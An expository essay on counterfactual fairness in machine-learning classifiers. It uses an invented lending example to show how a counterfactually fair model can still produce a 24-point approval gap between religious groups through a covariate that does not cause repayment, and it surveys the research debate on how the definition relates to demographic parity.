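# Why a counterfactually fair classifier can still favour one group through a covariate that does not cause the outcome

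## Counterfactual fairness, group gaps and causal graphs

A statistical model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for each person would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another race, sex, religion or other protected group. Such a model can still favour one group on average if it relies on a variable that differs between the groups without group membership causing the difference. That variable need not affect the outcome the model predicts.

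Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They worried that models trained on past decisions in lending, hiring, insurance and policing would reproduce past prejudice. They argued that deleting race or sex from the inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs can contain the same information.

Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 when there are two groups, and let Y be the outcome, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y, called a score when it is a probability and a decision when it is yes or no. X stands for the observed inputs. W is a non-causal covariate, an input that helps predict Y but does not cause it. The group gap is the difference between groups in average score or in the rate of favourable decisions.

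### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to X means that A affects X. Following the arrows forward from A leads to its descendants, the variables that A may affect, and following them backward leads to its ancestors. The arrows never form a loop.

Behind the arrows stand structural equations. Each one computes a variable from the variables that point to it, together with background factors that nobody has measured. Take an invented test on which examiners mark one group down by ten points. If U stands for everything else that shapes a candidate's score, the structural equation is

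X = U − 10·A

with A = 1 for the group that loses the points. Once the background factors have fixed values, the equations settle every other variable in the model.

An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. Setting A to 1 removes the influence of A's usual causes on A and leaves the other equations unchanged, much as a randomised experiment does when it assigns people to a treatment. Observing that A = 1 is different, because whatever makes A = 1 more likely will be more common among the people observed.

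A common cause can make two variables correlated even when neither affects the other. If the region a family comes from affects both a person's religion and the dialling code of their phone, knowing one helps to guess the other. But a person who converted to another religion would keep the same dialling code.

A collider is a variable with two causes. The causes may be unrelated in the population and still become associated once an analyst conditions on the collider, that is, looks only at cases where it has a certain value. Suppose two diseases are unrelated in the population, and a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. Any patient there who lacks one disease must have the other, so the two are associated among patients. Datasets about people often result from this kind of selection. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*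 (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes a bank that holds data only on its own customers, where both financial history and the protected attribute affect who becomes a customer. This selection alone can make the two associated in the bank's data.

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it transmits association unless something blocks it. Conditioning on a common cause, or on an intermediate step between cause and effect, blocks the path that runs through it. A collider blocks its path unless we condition on the collider or one of its descendants.

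### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to work out what a particular person's test score would have been in the other group. For example, a candidate with A = 1 might have scored 70 on the test above.

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the evidence. Since 70 = U − 10, this candidate has U = 80.
2. Action: intervene on A, replacing its equation with A = 0.
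3. Prediction: recompute the other variables with the inferred background factors. The counterfactual score is 80.

The evidence often does not determine a single value of U. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over U, so the counterfactual score has a distribution too. The recomputation in the third step changes only descendants of A, so a dialling code in the candidate's record would stay the same.

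Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair depends heavily on the causal model's equations, and data cannot fully settle which equations are right. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) compares two models. In one, the unexplained part of a person's X is the same whatever value A takes; in the other, each value of A has its own unexplained part. No experiment can tell these models apart, but a predictor can be counterfactually fair under one and not the other.

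It is also unclear what it means to change A. Anthis and Veitch discuss a court estimating a Black defendant's risk of reoffending. If he were White, would his parents or grandparents also have been White? Would he have grown up in the same neighbourhood? They leave these questions open, and most of the technical literature treats them as settled.

### The 2017 definition and Lemma 1

Write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction that the three steps produce when the intervention sets A to a′. For a person with inputs x in group a, Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if

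P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every combination of x and a, and every group a′ to which the person could have belonged. In words: given all that we know about this person, the prediction has the same distribution whether we leave the person's group as it is or change it.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same x and a, so the definition compares a person with their own counterfactual, not with someone from another group. "Counterfactual Fairness" therefore calls it an individual-level definition.

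On the invented test, a predictor that outputs the score X ignores group membership, but it is counterfactually unfair because the candidate's 70 would have been an 80 had they been in the other group. A predictor that outputs X + 10·A is counterfactually fair because it uses A to undo the examiners' penalty, giving 80 in both cases.

Cancelling the effect of A in this way requires knowing the equations exactly. Under Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper, which is easier to apply, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A. To prove this, let N be any variable that is not a descendant of A. Abduction gives one distribution for the background factors, which both sides of the definition share. The action step replaces only the equation for A. Since A does not appear in the equations for N or its ancestors, the prediction step gives N the same distribution under a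 and a′. The same holds for any function of such variables.

The proof does not depend on how N is distributed across the groups, so the lemma holds even if N is much higher in one group than in the other.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, with first-year grades as the outcome. They judged that race and sex affect both entrance-test scores and earlier grades, so no observed input was a non-descendant of race and sex. They therefore built the predictor from unobserved quantities. One version inferred a hidden variable called knowledge. Another subtracted from each score the part that race and sex predict and used the remainder. The typical prediction error was 0.929 with the hidden variable and 0.918 with the remainders, against 0.873 for a model that used every input. For both versions, they made an important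 assumption that is separate from counterfactual fairness, namely that the extracted quantities were independent of race and sex.

Ancestors of A are also non-descendants of A, so a predictor may use them. This can look odd, because if race is a protected attribute, a model could apparently still use the race of a person's mother. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault would lie with the list of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race. Silva, one of the four authors, later wrote that this was advice about choosing A, not a requirement of the definition. In the dialling-code example, the model may therefore use the family's region unless someone decides to protect region as well.

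### Three criteria for groups

Group criteria compare one set of people with another, and anyone who has a table of A, Y and Ŷ can check them without a causal model. Demographic parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity compares the rate of favourable decisions in one whole group with the rate in the other. For scores, it requires the full distribution to be the same in both groups, which makes the group gap zero.

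Equalised odds holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

It compares people who had the same outcome: borrowers who repaid with borrowers who repaid, and defaulters with defaulters.

Calibration by group holds when

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Calibration requires scores to match outcome rates within each group, so among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent of each group have the outcome. Anthis and Veitch use a weaker version, which only requires the outcome rate at each score to be the same across groups.

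If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its outcome rate. For example, if 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other repay, the average scores must be 0.60 and 0.50, so demographic parity fails.

Researchers have disagreed about how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that the two are close to equivalent. One half of their argument starts from counterfactual fairness, which implies that group 0 as a whole would have received the same distribution of predictions had all its members belonged to group 1. If the two groups are also alike in every background factor, group 0 after this change would look exactly like the actual group 1, so the two groups must already have the same distribution of predictions, as demographic parity requires.

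The argument depends on the assumption that the groups are alike in their background factors. Rosenblatt and Witter justify this on the grounds that background variables have no arrows coming into them, and that no causal model they knew of had an arrow into A. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of university admissions, again on the condition that there is no confounding (association through unmeasured common causes). If A shares a common cause with some input, or selection links the two, the groups differ in something that A did not produce, and the argument fails. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) has a result consistent with this. In its causal model, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people who share a value of a further variable, so there can still be a gap between whole groups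 if they differ in that variable.

Silva rejects the equivalence in both directions. His counterexample to the claim that parity implies counterfactual fairness is a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person's X is above or below their own group's average. If X is normally distributed, these scores have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. But someone who is one standard deviation above average in their own group might have been below average in the other. Whether they would have been depends on the correlation between the person's two potential values of X, which cannot be determined from the data because nobody ever observes both values.

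### Two meanings of "non-causal"

Writers call a variable W non-causal in two senses that are easy to confuse. They may mean that W has no effect on the outcome Y, or that A has no effect on W, which makes W a non-descendant of A. Anthis and Veitch distinguish the two by using separate symbols for the part of the input that does not affect Y and the part that A does not affect.

A variable W can be affected by the protected attribute A without affecting the outcome Y, or affect Y without being affected by A. In an example of the first case from Kusner and colleagues, race (A) affects whether people drive red cars (W), but red cars do not cause accidents (Y). An insurer that set prices by car colour alone would violate counterfactual fairness. The region in the dialling-code example illustrates the second case if Y is income, because religion does not affect which region a family comes from,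 but the region's job market does affect income. A model that uses region is counterfactually fair and may well produce a group gap, but its defenders can point out that region is part of what makes incomes differ.

The dialling code meets both conditions of the strict puzzle. Religion does not affect the code, so Lemma 1 lets the model use it, and the code does not affect income, so nobody can defend the resulting gap by saying that dialling codes make people poorer. The code still predicts income because region affects both, and it is most useful to a model that has no record of region. If one religion is concentrated in a poor region, its members will on average receive lower predicted incomes than other people, even when they earn the same. Hair length in face photographs is a less contrived candidate. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and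 colleagues, 2026) points out that hair length correlates with the facial features that mark a person's sex, although those features do not cause hair length.

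## A worked example with a 24-point gap

The dialling-code example shows how a gap can arise, but not how large it can be. This section uses an invented loan example with round numbers so that every step can be computed exactly.

A lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). The protected attribute A is religion, with half the applicants in group 1 and half in group 0. The lender's only input is W, which records whether the applicant uses a certain payment app. Two other variables matter, but the lender sees neither. R is which of two equally large regions the applicant comes from. U is carefulness with money, and half the applicants are careful (U = 1) whatever their region or religion.

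The causal graph has four arrows: R → A, R → W, U → W and U → Y. Region affects both religion and app use, and carefulness affects both app use and repayment. Religion affects none of the other variables, and app use does not affect repayment.

In group 1, 80% of applicants come from region 1, against 20% in group 0. Careful applicants repay with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.5. App use depends on carefulness and region:

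| Share who use the app | From region 1 | From region 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful (U = 1) | 90% | 50% |
| Not careful (U = 0) | 50% | 10% |

Real lenders use inputs of this kind. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (2020) analyses about 417,000 applications to a large online lender in India, which recorded the apps on applicants' phones. Customers without a financial app were about one and a half times as likely to default as those with one, even after controlling for salary, age and education. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied a German online furniture shop in *On the Rise of FinTechs* and found that default rates differed as much between iOS and Android users as between people with a median credit score and people at the 80th percentile. They expected regulators to watch whether such data are proxies for variables that lenders may not use.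 The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) notes that complex models may contain variables with "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness".

The invented example assumes that the app or the phone has no effect on repayment, and that religion has no effect on which one a person uses. Neither study shows that either assumption is true.

### From the app to a score

Half the applicants are careful, so the repayment rate is

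0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Religion and region do not enter this calculation. Both groups repay at 70%, and the outcome gap is zero.

The best score that the lender can compute from W alone is the repayment rate among people with the same W. To find it, we first need to know how many app users are careful. Since the regions are equally large, 70% of careful people use the app (the average of 90% and 50%), as do 30% of the others (the average of 50% and 10%). There are as many careful people as careless ones, so 70% of app users are careful, and 30% of non-users. The two scores follow:

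P(Y = 1 | W = 1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

P(Y = 1 | W = 0) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

A model trained for accuracy will use this 16-point difference, although the app has no effect on repayment. If the lender installed the app on every phone, everyone would score 0.78, but 70% would still repay.

### From the score to the gap

In region 1, 70% of people use the app, and in region 0, 30% do. The groups draw on the two regions in different proportions:

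P(W = 1 | A = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(W = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The average score is therefore 0.62 × 0.78 + 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.719 in group 1 and 0.38 × 0.78 + 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.681 in group 0. The difference is 0.038, which looks small.

But a lender has to approve or refuse each applicant. With a cut-off at 0.70, it approves everyone who has the app and refuses everyone else, so it approves 62% of group 1 and 38% of group 0. This 24-point gap in decisions is about six times the gap in average scores. Moving the cut-off a little would not help, because any cut-off above 0.62 and up to 0.78 approves the same people. A lower cut-off approves everyone, and a higher one approves no one.

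Region accounts for the entire 24-point gap. The two religious groups differ by 60 points in the share who come from region 1, and the regions differ by 40 points in app use, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Within each region, the lender approves both religions at the same rate.

### Changing one applicant's religion

To test for counterfactual fairness, we need a structural equation for W. We give each applicant a background number E, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The applicant uses the app if E is below the share in the table for their region and carefulness.

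Suppose an applicant from group 0 does not have the app, scores 0.62 and gets no loan. After abduction, this applicant has a 90% chance of coming from region 0 and a 34% chance of being careful. The action step sets A to 1 but leaves region unchanged, because the arrow runs from region to religion. In the prediction step, we recompute W from R, U and E. None of these has changed, so the applicant still lacks the app, scores 0.62 and gets no loan.

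The same holds for every other applicant, so the lender's rule is counterfactually fair, as Lemma 1 implies. The rule also meets a stricter definition that Kusner and colleagues considered but did not adopt, which requires a person's two predictions to be equal with probability 1, not just to have the same distribution.

This result depends on what we choose to change. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, argue that intervening on race and similar characteristics may not make sense in the usual formalism. They propose holding the protected characteristic fixed and imagining different starting conditions instead. In the loan example, that could mean asking what would have happened to a member of group 0 if they had come from the other region.

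Out of 100 people from region 0, 70 lack the app. Had the same 100 come from region 1, only 30 would lack it. Under the equation for W, everyone who has the app in region 0 would still have it had they come from region 1, so 40 of the 70 would gain it. This means that 57% of the people the lender refuses in region 0 would have received a loan had they come from region 1.

### Who loses

The approval rates alone do not show whether the lender turns away people who would have repaid. For that, we need app use by carefulness within each group. In group 1, 82% of careful people have the app (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 42% of the others. In group 0, the figures are 58% and 18%. Of every 1,000 applicants in either group, 700 would repay, and 450 of those are careful. This gives the following counts:

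| Per 1,000 applicants | Group 1 | Group 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, lender approves | 474 | 306 |
| Would repay, lender refuses | 226 | 394 |
| Would default, lender approves | 146 | 74 |
| Would default, lender refuses | 154 | 226 |

Among people who would repay, the lender approves 67.7% of group 1 (474 of 700) and 43.7% of group 0 (306 of 700). Among people who would default, it approves 48.7% of group 1 and 24.7% of group 0. The gap is 24 points in both cases, which violates equalised odds and means that differences in repayment explain none of it.

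Region 0 accounts for 360 of the 394 creditworthy people the lender refuses in group 0, and 90 of the 226 it refuses in group 1. A creditworthy applicant from region 0 has a 35.7% chance of approval whatever their religion, compared with 75.7% for one from region 1. So the rule also hurts members of group 1 from region 0, but it hurts group 0 more because four-fifths of its members come from that region.

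Among people who get loans, 80.5% of group 0 (306 of 380) repay, against 76.5% of group 1 (474 of 620). Careless people rarely have the app in region 0, so having it is better evidence of carefulness there than in region 1. About 76% of app users in group 0 are careful, compared with 66% in group 1. The lender gives all app users a score of 0.78, which is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1. The score of 0.62 for non-users is also too low for group 0, where 63.5% of them would repay, and too high for group 1, where 59.5% would. The scores are therefore not calibrated by group.

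The economist Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test" for discrimination, in which a higher repayment rate among one group's approved borrowers suggests that the lender may be accepting only that group's exceptionally good applicants. The test can mislead when both groups face the same cut-off, because one group's approved borrowers may be further above it on average. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that this can happen in practice, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

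Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, therefore combine repayment rates with approval rates. They prove that a group with both lower approval and higher repayment must face a higher cut-off, provided that the group's share of the people at each probability of repayment only rises or only falls as that probability increases. They found that this condition roughly held in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches.

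The loan example shows the pattern that Gaebler and Goel look for in their test, with 38% approval and 80.5% repayment in group 0 against 62% and 76.5% in group 1. Yet the lender applies the same cut-off of 0.70 to everyone. Replacing its scores with the true repayment rates for each combination of app and group would not change who is approved, because 80.5% and 76.5% are above 0.70 and 63.5% and 59.5% are below it. The test goes wrong because its condition fails. From the lowest of these four rates to the highest, the groups alternate in the order 1, 0, 1, 0. Gaebler and Goel also give their own example of a uniform cut-off that produces the same pattern.

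I would still call the pattern a sign of a harder test for group 0, though the difficulty comes from the input rather than the cut-off. A careful person has an 82% chance of passing in group 1 and a 58% chance in group 0. Gaebler and Goel remark that when their condition fails, one might wonder whether decision makers are ignoring important information to hide an intent to discriminate, as lenders did when they used redlining to deny loans to racial minorities. The lender in this example has no such intent and simply lacks a direct measure of carefulness.

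### Why this is not a paradox

Religion can make no difference to anyone's loan even though one religion gets far fewer loans, because the counterfactual test and the group gap make different comparisons. The test compares each applicant with the same applicant under another religion, keeping region, carefulness and phone the same. The gap compares 1,000 people of one religion with 1,000 of another, most of whom come from a different region.

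A theorem in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) separates the two comparisons. Let Ŷ be the lender's decision, and Ŷ(a) the decision when an intervention sets religion to a. The group gap is then the sum of two differences:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

= [P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1)] + [P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0)]

= [0.62 − 0.62] + [0.62 − 0.38]

= 0 + 0.24

The first bracket measures the effect of changing religion while keeping the people the same. Counterfactual fairness makes this effect zero, but it doesn't limit the second bracket, which compares different people under the same religion setting.

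Kusner and colleagues warn about a similar confusion in the supplement to their paper. Suppose two candidates, one from each group, both scored 70 on the examiners' test from the previous section. The predictor that undoes the penalty gives 80 to the candidate who lost ten points and 70 to the other. Neither prediction would change if that candidate's group did. The predictions differ because the candidates have different background factors, although their equal test scores can make group membership seem to be the reason.

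The same distinction is basic to medical statistics. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses an invented population of 20 people, 13 of whom receive a heart transplant. Ten would die whether everyone or nobody had the transplant, so on average it has no effect. Yet 7 of the 13 people who receive it die, against 3 of the 7 who do not, because the two groups differed to begin with. The transplant harms six people and helps six others, so its effects cancel out, whereas in the loan example religion has no effect on any applicant.

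If a coin toss decided each person's religion, the gap would disappear without any change to the lender's model. Both groups would draw half their members from each region, so half of each group would have the app, and the lender would approve 50% of both.

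## Which causal structures let the gap through

The gap in the loan example came from region, which affected both religion and app use. A non-causal covariate W can also differ between groups because the protected attribute A causes it, because it causes A, or because of how the sample was selected. These cases differ in whether a counterfactually fair model may use W alone, and in whether it helps to protect the causes of A as well, as Kusner and colleagues advise.

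| Link between W and A | May the model use W alone? | If the causes of A are protected too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A causes W | No | Still no |
| A and W share a cause | Yes | No |
| W causes A | Yes | No |
| Only selection links them | Yes | Still yes |

### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the first case with an insurer that sets prices by predicted accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. If A is race and W is car colour, the graph is A → W ← U → Y.

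Car colour predicts accidents because it is a clue to the driver's aggressiveness. An insurer that ignores race and prices by colour will charge members of that race more on average, although they drive no worse. This violates counterfactual fairness, because some drivers would have had a car of a different colour, and so a different price, if their race had been different.

The supplement to the 2017 paper works through a linear version:

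W = αA + βU

Y = γU

A least-squares regression of Y on W alone predicts λW, where

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U))

For example, let W be a scale of redness, with α = 2, β = γ = 1 and Var(U) = 1. If the two groups are equally large, Var(A) is 1/4 and λ is 0.5. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 then raises W by 2 and the predicted accident rate by 1. The average predictions for the two races also differ by 1, although their true accident rates are equal.

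A regression on both inputs gives W a coefficient of γ/β and A a coefficient of −αγ/β. With the same numbers,

Ŷ = W − 2A = (2A + U) − 2A = U

The insurer now charges for aggressiveness alone. Changing a driver's race still moves W by 2, but the second term cancels the change, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. The group gap also disappears, because aggressiveness has the same distribution in both races. In this model, adding race to the inputs removes the unfairness caused by leaving it out.

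In the linear model, the cancellation fails whenever Y depends on race. W and A together determine U exactly, so the regression reproduces Y and its prediction depends on race too. Kusner and colleagues give two examples where regressing on both inputs is counterfactually unfair for this reason. In one, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing makes arrests depend on neighbourhood. In the other, a university predicts its students' later success, which depends on gender because of discrimination.

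Counterfactual fairness would also fail if the insurer recorded only whether a car is red. W and A would no longer determine U, and a driver could receive a different prediction had they belonged to the other group, because their car might then have been another colour.

### Protecting the causes of A

In the other three cases W is not a descendant of A, so by Lemma 1 a counterfactually fair model can use it. The results can look absurd when W causes A. Suppose a lender records the religion of each applicant's mother, which affects the applicant's own religion. If region affects both the mother's religion and the family's income, her religion helps predict repayment without causing it. Suppose also that 90% of applicants in each group share their mother's religion. A lender that approves only applicants whose mothers belong to religion 1 then approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, yet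 its rule is counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues would protect the mother's religion, just as they would a mother's race. They expect the protected set to be closed under ancestry, meaning that it contains every direct and indirect cause of its members. A common cause of A and W is an ancestor of A, so it is protected too. Once region is protected in the loan example, app use is a descendant of a protected attribute. The lender's rule then fails the test because some applicants would have had the app if they had come from the other region.

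The advice is hard to follow because someone has to know that region matters, and the lender in the example never recorded it. Protecting region also restricts the use of every variable that region affects, including some a lender could reasonably want, such as local job prospects.

There may also be no natural point at which to stop adding variables to the protected set. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the race a child is born to is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the protected set doesn't remove the problem, because the parents' race is correlated with their own families' education, wealth and neighbourhood.

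Silva says the passage on ancestry was added to the 2017 paper after a discussion with conference reviewers, and that its wording caused confusion. In his view, a modeller may choose to protect some ancestors of A, some variables that are not ancestors, or nothing beyond A. If so, counterfactual fairness alone cannot determine whether the lender's 24-point gap is acceptable.

### Selection into the data

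Protecting the causes of A does nothing about selection, because A and W need not have any cause in common.

In a variant of the loan example, region plays no part and half of each religion has the payment app. App users still repay at 78% and other people at 62%. A bank has data only on its own customers. It accepted everyone from group 1 who wanted an account, but in group 0 it accepted 90% of app users and 30% of the others. As a result, 75% of its group 0 customers have the app, compared with 50% of its group 1 customers. If the bank lends to customers who score above 0.70, it approves 75% of those in group 0 and 50% of those in group 1.

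Religion does not affect app use here, and the two have no common cause, so the rule is counterfactually fair and the protected set is already closed under ancestry. Yet the gap is 25 points, while repayment rates differ by only 4 points (74% against 70%). The gap favours the group that the bank was more reluctant to accept. Among everyone who wanted an account, 45% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 get a loan.

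Selection also undermines the causal models that people use to check for counterfactual fairness. Fawkes and colleagues observe that nearly all such models in the literature combine ancestral closure with background factors that are independent of one another. Together, these assumptions imply what statisticians call ignorability:

X(a) is independent of A, for every group a

Here X(a) is the value a person's inputs would take if an intervention set their group to a. Ignorability means that if the members of one group had belonged to the other, their inputs would have had the same distribution as those of the other group's actual members. In a trial, assigning treatment at random guarantees this.

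Ignorability is not guaranteed in law school data. It would mean that all the men who applied to law school would still have gone to college and taken the entrance test if they had been born female, and that their grades would have matched those of the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have been there if they had been women.

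They then make the assumption as favourable as they can. Suppose ignorability does hold for sex at birth in a country's whole population, and let S = 1 for people who enter the dataset. They prove that it survives selection only if, for every combination of inputs x and groups a and a′,

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

In words, changing a person's sex must multiply their chance of entering the data by the same factor for everyone, namely the ratio of the two sexes' overall entry rates.

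The condition can be checked on Adult, a widely used dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included. Inclusion followed fixed rules, such as positive working hours and yearly earnings above 100 dollars, so a woman who met the rules was certain to be included. Under the condition, her chance of inclusion had she been a man would have to be 1/0.48, or about 2.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no model of the usual kind gives correct counterfactuals for these data. A dataset that passes this test may still violate ignorability.

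Fawkes and colleagues use the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study to show how a wrong counterfactual can affect an applicant. Someone who manages to apply to law school despite the disability is probably exceptional, but the usual model would assume that such applicants would be average without it. Silva objects that if the disability never raises a score, a suitable counterfactually fair predictor will rate a disabled applicant at least as highly as another applicant with the same score.

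Suppose a disability lowers an applicant's score by 15 points, but so few disabled people overcome it to apply that those who do score only 5 points below other applicants on average. A model fitted to applicants would estimate the effect at 5 points and adjust a disabled applicant's score from 70 to 75, when the true counterfactual score is 85. This adjustment satisfies Silva's guarantee but leaves the applicant 10 points short.

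Fawkes and colleagues argue against trying to avoid the problem by imagining that an applicant's sex changes only at the moment of application. Grades and test scores come earlier, so they would stay the same. The counterfactual would then change only one entry on the form, and a model that never reads that entry would pass automatically.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

These gaps are possible only because counterfactual fairness does not always imply demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's argument that it does, set out in the first section, fails when a common cause or selection links A to the background factors.

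To argue in the other direction, they start with any predictor that satisfies parity and call its output the latent variable U. They then define a new predictor that returns U. Parity makes U independent of A, and the new predictor's output does not change when A changes and U stays fixed, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva replies that Rosenblatt and Witter confuse a mathematical construction with a cause. A number computed from a person's inputs is not a background factor, even if it is labelled U, because the inputs, and therefore the number, might have been different had the person belonged to another group. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they build a causal model of their own choice, so their proof shows that the predictor is counterfactually fair under some causal model. It does not show what would have happened in the actual world.

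Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law school data. Three follow the methods of the 2017 paper, and one is an ordinary linear regression on all inputs, including race and sex. The other two adjust that regression's predictions. One rescales them to the same mean and spread in every group, and the other moves each person from their percentile within their group to the same percentile of the whole population. They tested for group gaps with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether some groups' predictions tend to rank above others'. A larger statistic is stronger evidence of a gap.

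| Predictor | Kruskal-Wallis statistic | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inputs | 829 | 0.881 |
| All inputs except race and sex | 221 | 0.933 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.346 | 0.936 |
| Remainders after removing race and sex | 69.3 | 0.908 |
| Same mean and spread in every group | 0.165 | 0.919 |
| Same percentiles in every group | 0.035 | 0.921 |

The two simple adjustments removed any detectable gap and had smaller errors than the predictor based on inferred knowledge. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that these adjustments outperform the causal methods. Silva objects to the comparison, partly because the second row stands in for a method that was supposed to use only non-descendants of A. The predictor in that row omits race and sex but keeps all their descendants.

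The predictor based on remainders is counterfactually fair under its own causal model, because changing race or sex in that model leaves the remainders unchanged. Yet its predictions clearly differ between groups (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Rosenblatt and Witter explain that the remainders were not independent of race and sex, and Silva attributes such results to causal models that do not fit the world.

Rosenblatt and Witter also objected that, in a sample of 40 Black men, the causal methods ranked the men in very different orders, while the simple adjustments kept the order of the original regression. Silva answers that we should expect predictors using different information to disagree. He found that the regression's ranking also matched the students' true first-year grades poorly, so he sees little reason to preserve it.

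Fawkes and colleagues had already shown that a predictor satisfies parity on a dataset if it is counterfactually fair under a model that fits the data and has ancestral closure and independent background factors. Rosenblatt and Witter cite this as independent support for their claim. But Fawkes and colleagues also prove a corollary about the true causal model. Assuming that ignorability holds in the whole population, all predictors that are counterfactually fair under the true model satisfy parity if and only if ignorability also holds among the people selected.

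This largely settles the dispute in Silva's favour. Counterfactual fairness rules out a gap between groups that are alike in everything A did not cause, but it can allow one when the groups differ in any of those things.

### Which group criterion holds under which graph

Anthis and Veitch ask a more precise question than whether counterfactual fairness and parity are equivalent. Given a causal graph, which group criterion, if any, does a counterfactually fair predictor satisfy? They assume that such a predictor depends only on the part of the input that A does not affect, which plays the role of W here. Their Theorem 2 then reads the answer off the paths in the graph:

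- Demographic parity holds if no open path connects W and A.
- Equalised odds holds if no open path connects W and A once we condition on the outcome Y.
- Calibration by group holds if no open path connects Y and A once we condition on W.

They apply the theorem to three common ways in which data become biased.

The first is measurement error. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending learns from recorded crimes, and race affects whether the police and prosecutors record a crime but not whether a person commits one. The path from W to A is then W → actual crime → recorded crime ← A. Recorded crime is a collider, so the path is blocked and demographic parity holds. Conditioning on recorded crime opens the path, so equalised odds fails.

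The second structure is selection on the outcome, or "label". A hospital's dataset may contain only people who had laboratory tests. People with a disease (Y) are more likely to be tested (S = 1), and socioeconomic status (A) also affects who is tested. Restricting the data to S = 1 opens the path W → Y → S ← A, so a demographic gap can appear. Conditioning on Y closes the path, which gives equalised odds.

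The third structure is selection on predictors, as in the first section's example of a bank that has data only on its own customers. The path A → S ← W → Y is open in the selected data, and conditioning on W closes it, so the scores are calibrated. The invented bank above behaves the same way, even though its W does not cause Y. Its scores are calibrated, since app users repay at 78% in both groups, but among customers who would repay, it approves 79% of group 0 and 56% of group 1.

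Anthis and Veitch checked these results on the Adult data. They gave each person a simulated protected attribute at random and let it affect one of the inputs, the person's recorded race. They then introduced each bias separately and measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor, built by averaging over the two groups, was from each criterion. The differences below are in percentage points, and zero means that the criterion holds:

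| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, the criterion the theorem identifies is close to zero and the other two are not. Under both kinds of selection, a demographic gap of 13 or 14 points remains, even though nothing confounds the simulated attribute.

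That last condition is crucial. Anthis and Veitch consider only cases where A is exogenous, meaning that it shares no cause with the inputs or the outcome. They find this reasonable because other variables in a model typically do not cause a protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues likewise expect demographic attributes and outcomes to be unconfounded. The condition holds in the experiment because a random number decided each person's group.

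The loan example breaks it, since region causes both religion and app use. The path A ← R → W is open, so demographic parity fails. Equalised odds fails too, because the path does not pass through Y and conditioning on repayment leaves it open. Calibration fails because app use is a collider on the path A ← R → W ← U → Y, so conditioning on app use links religion to carefulness. This is why app users in the two groups repaid at different rates. A regulator who used any of the three criteria to test for counterfactual fairness would wrongly conclude that the lender had failed.

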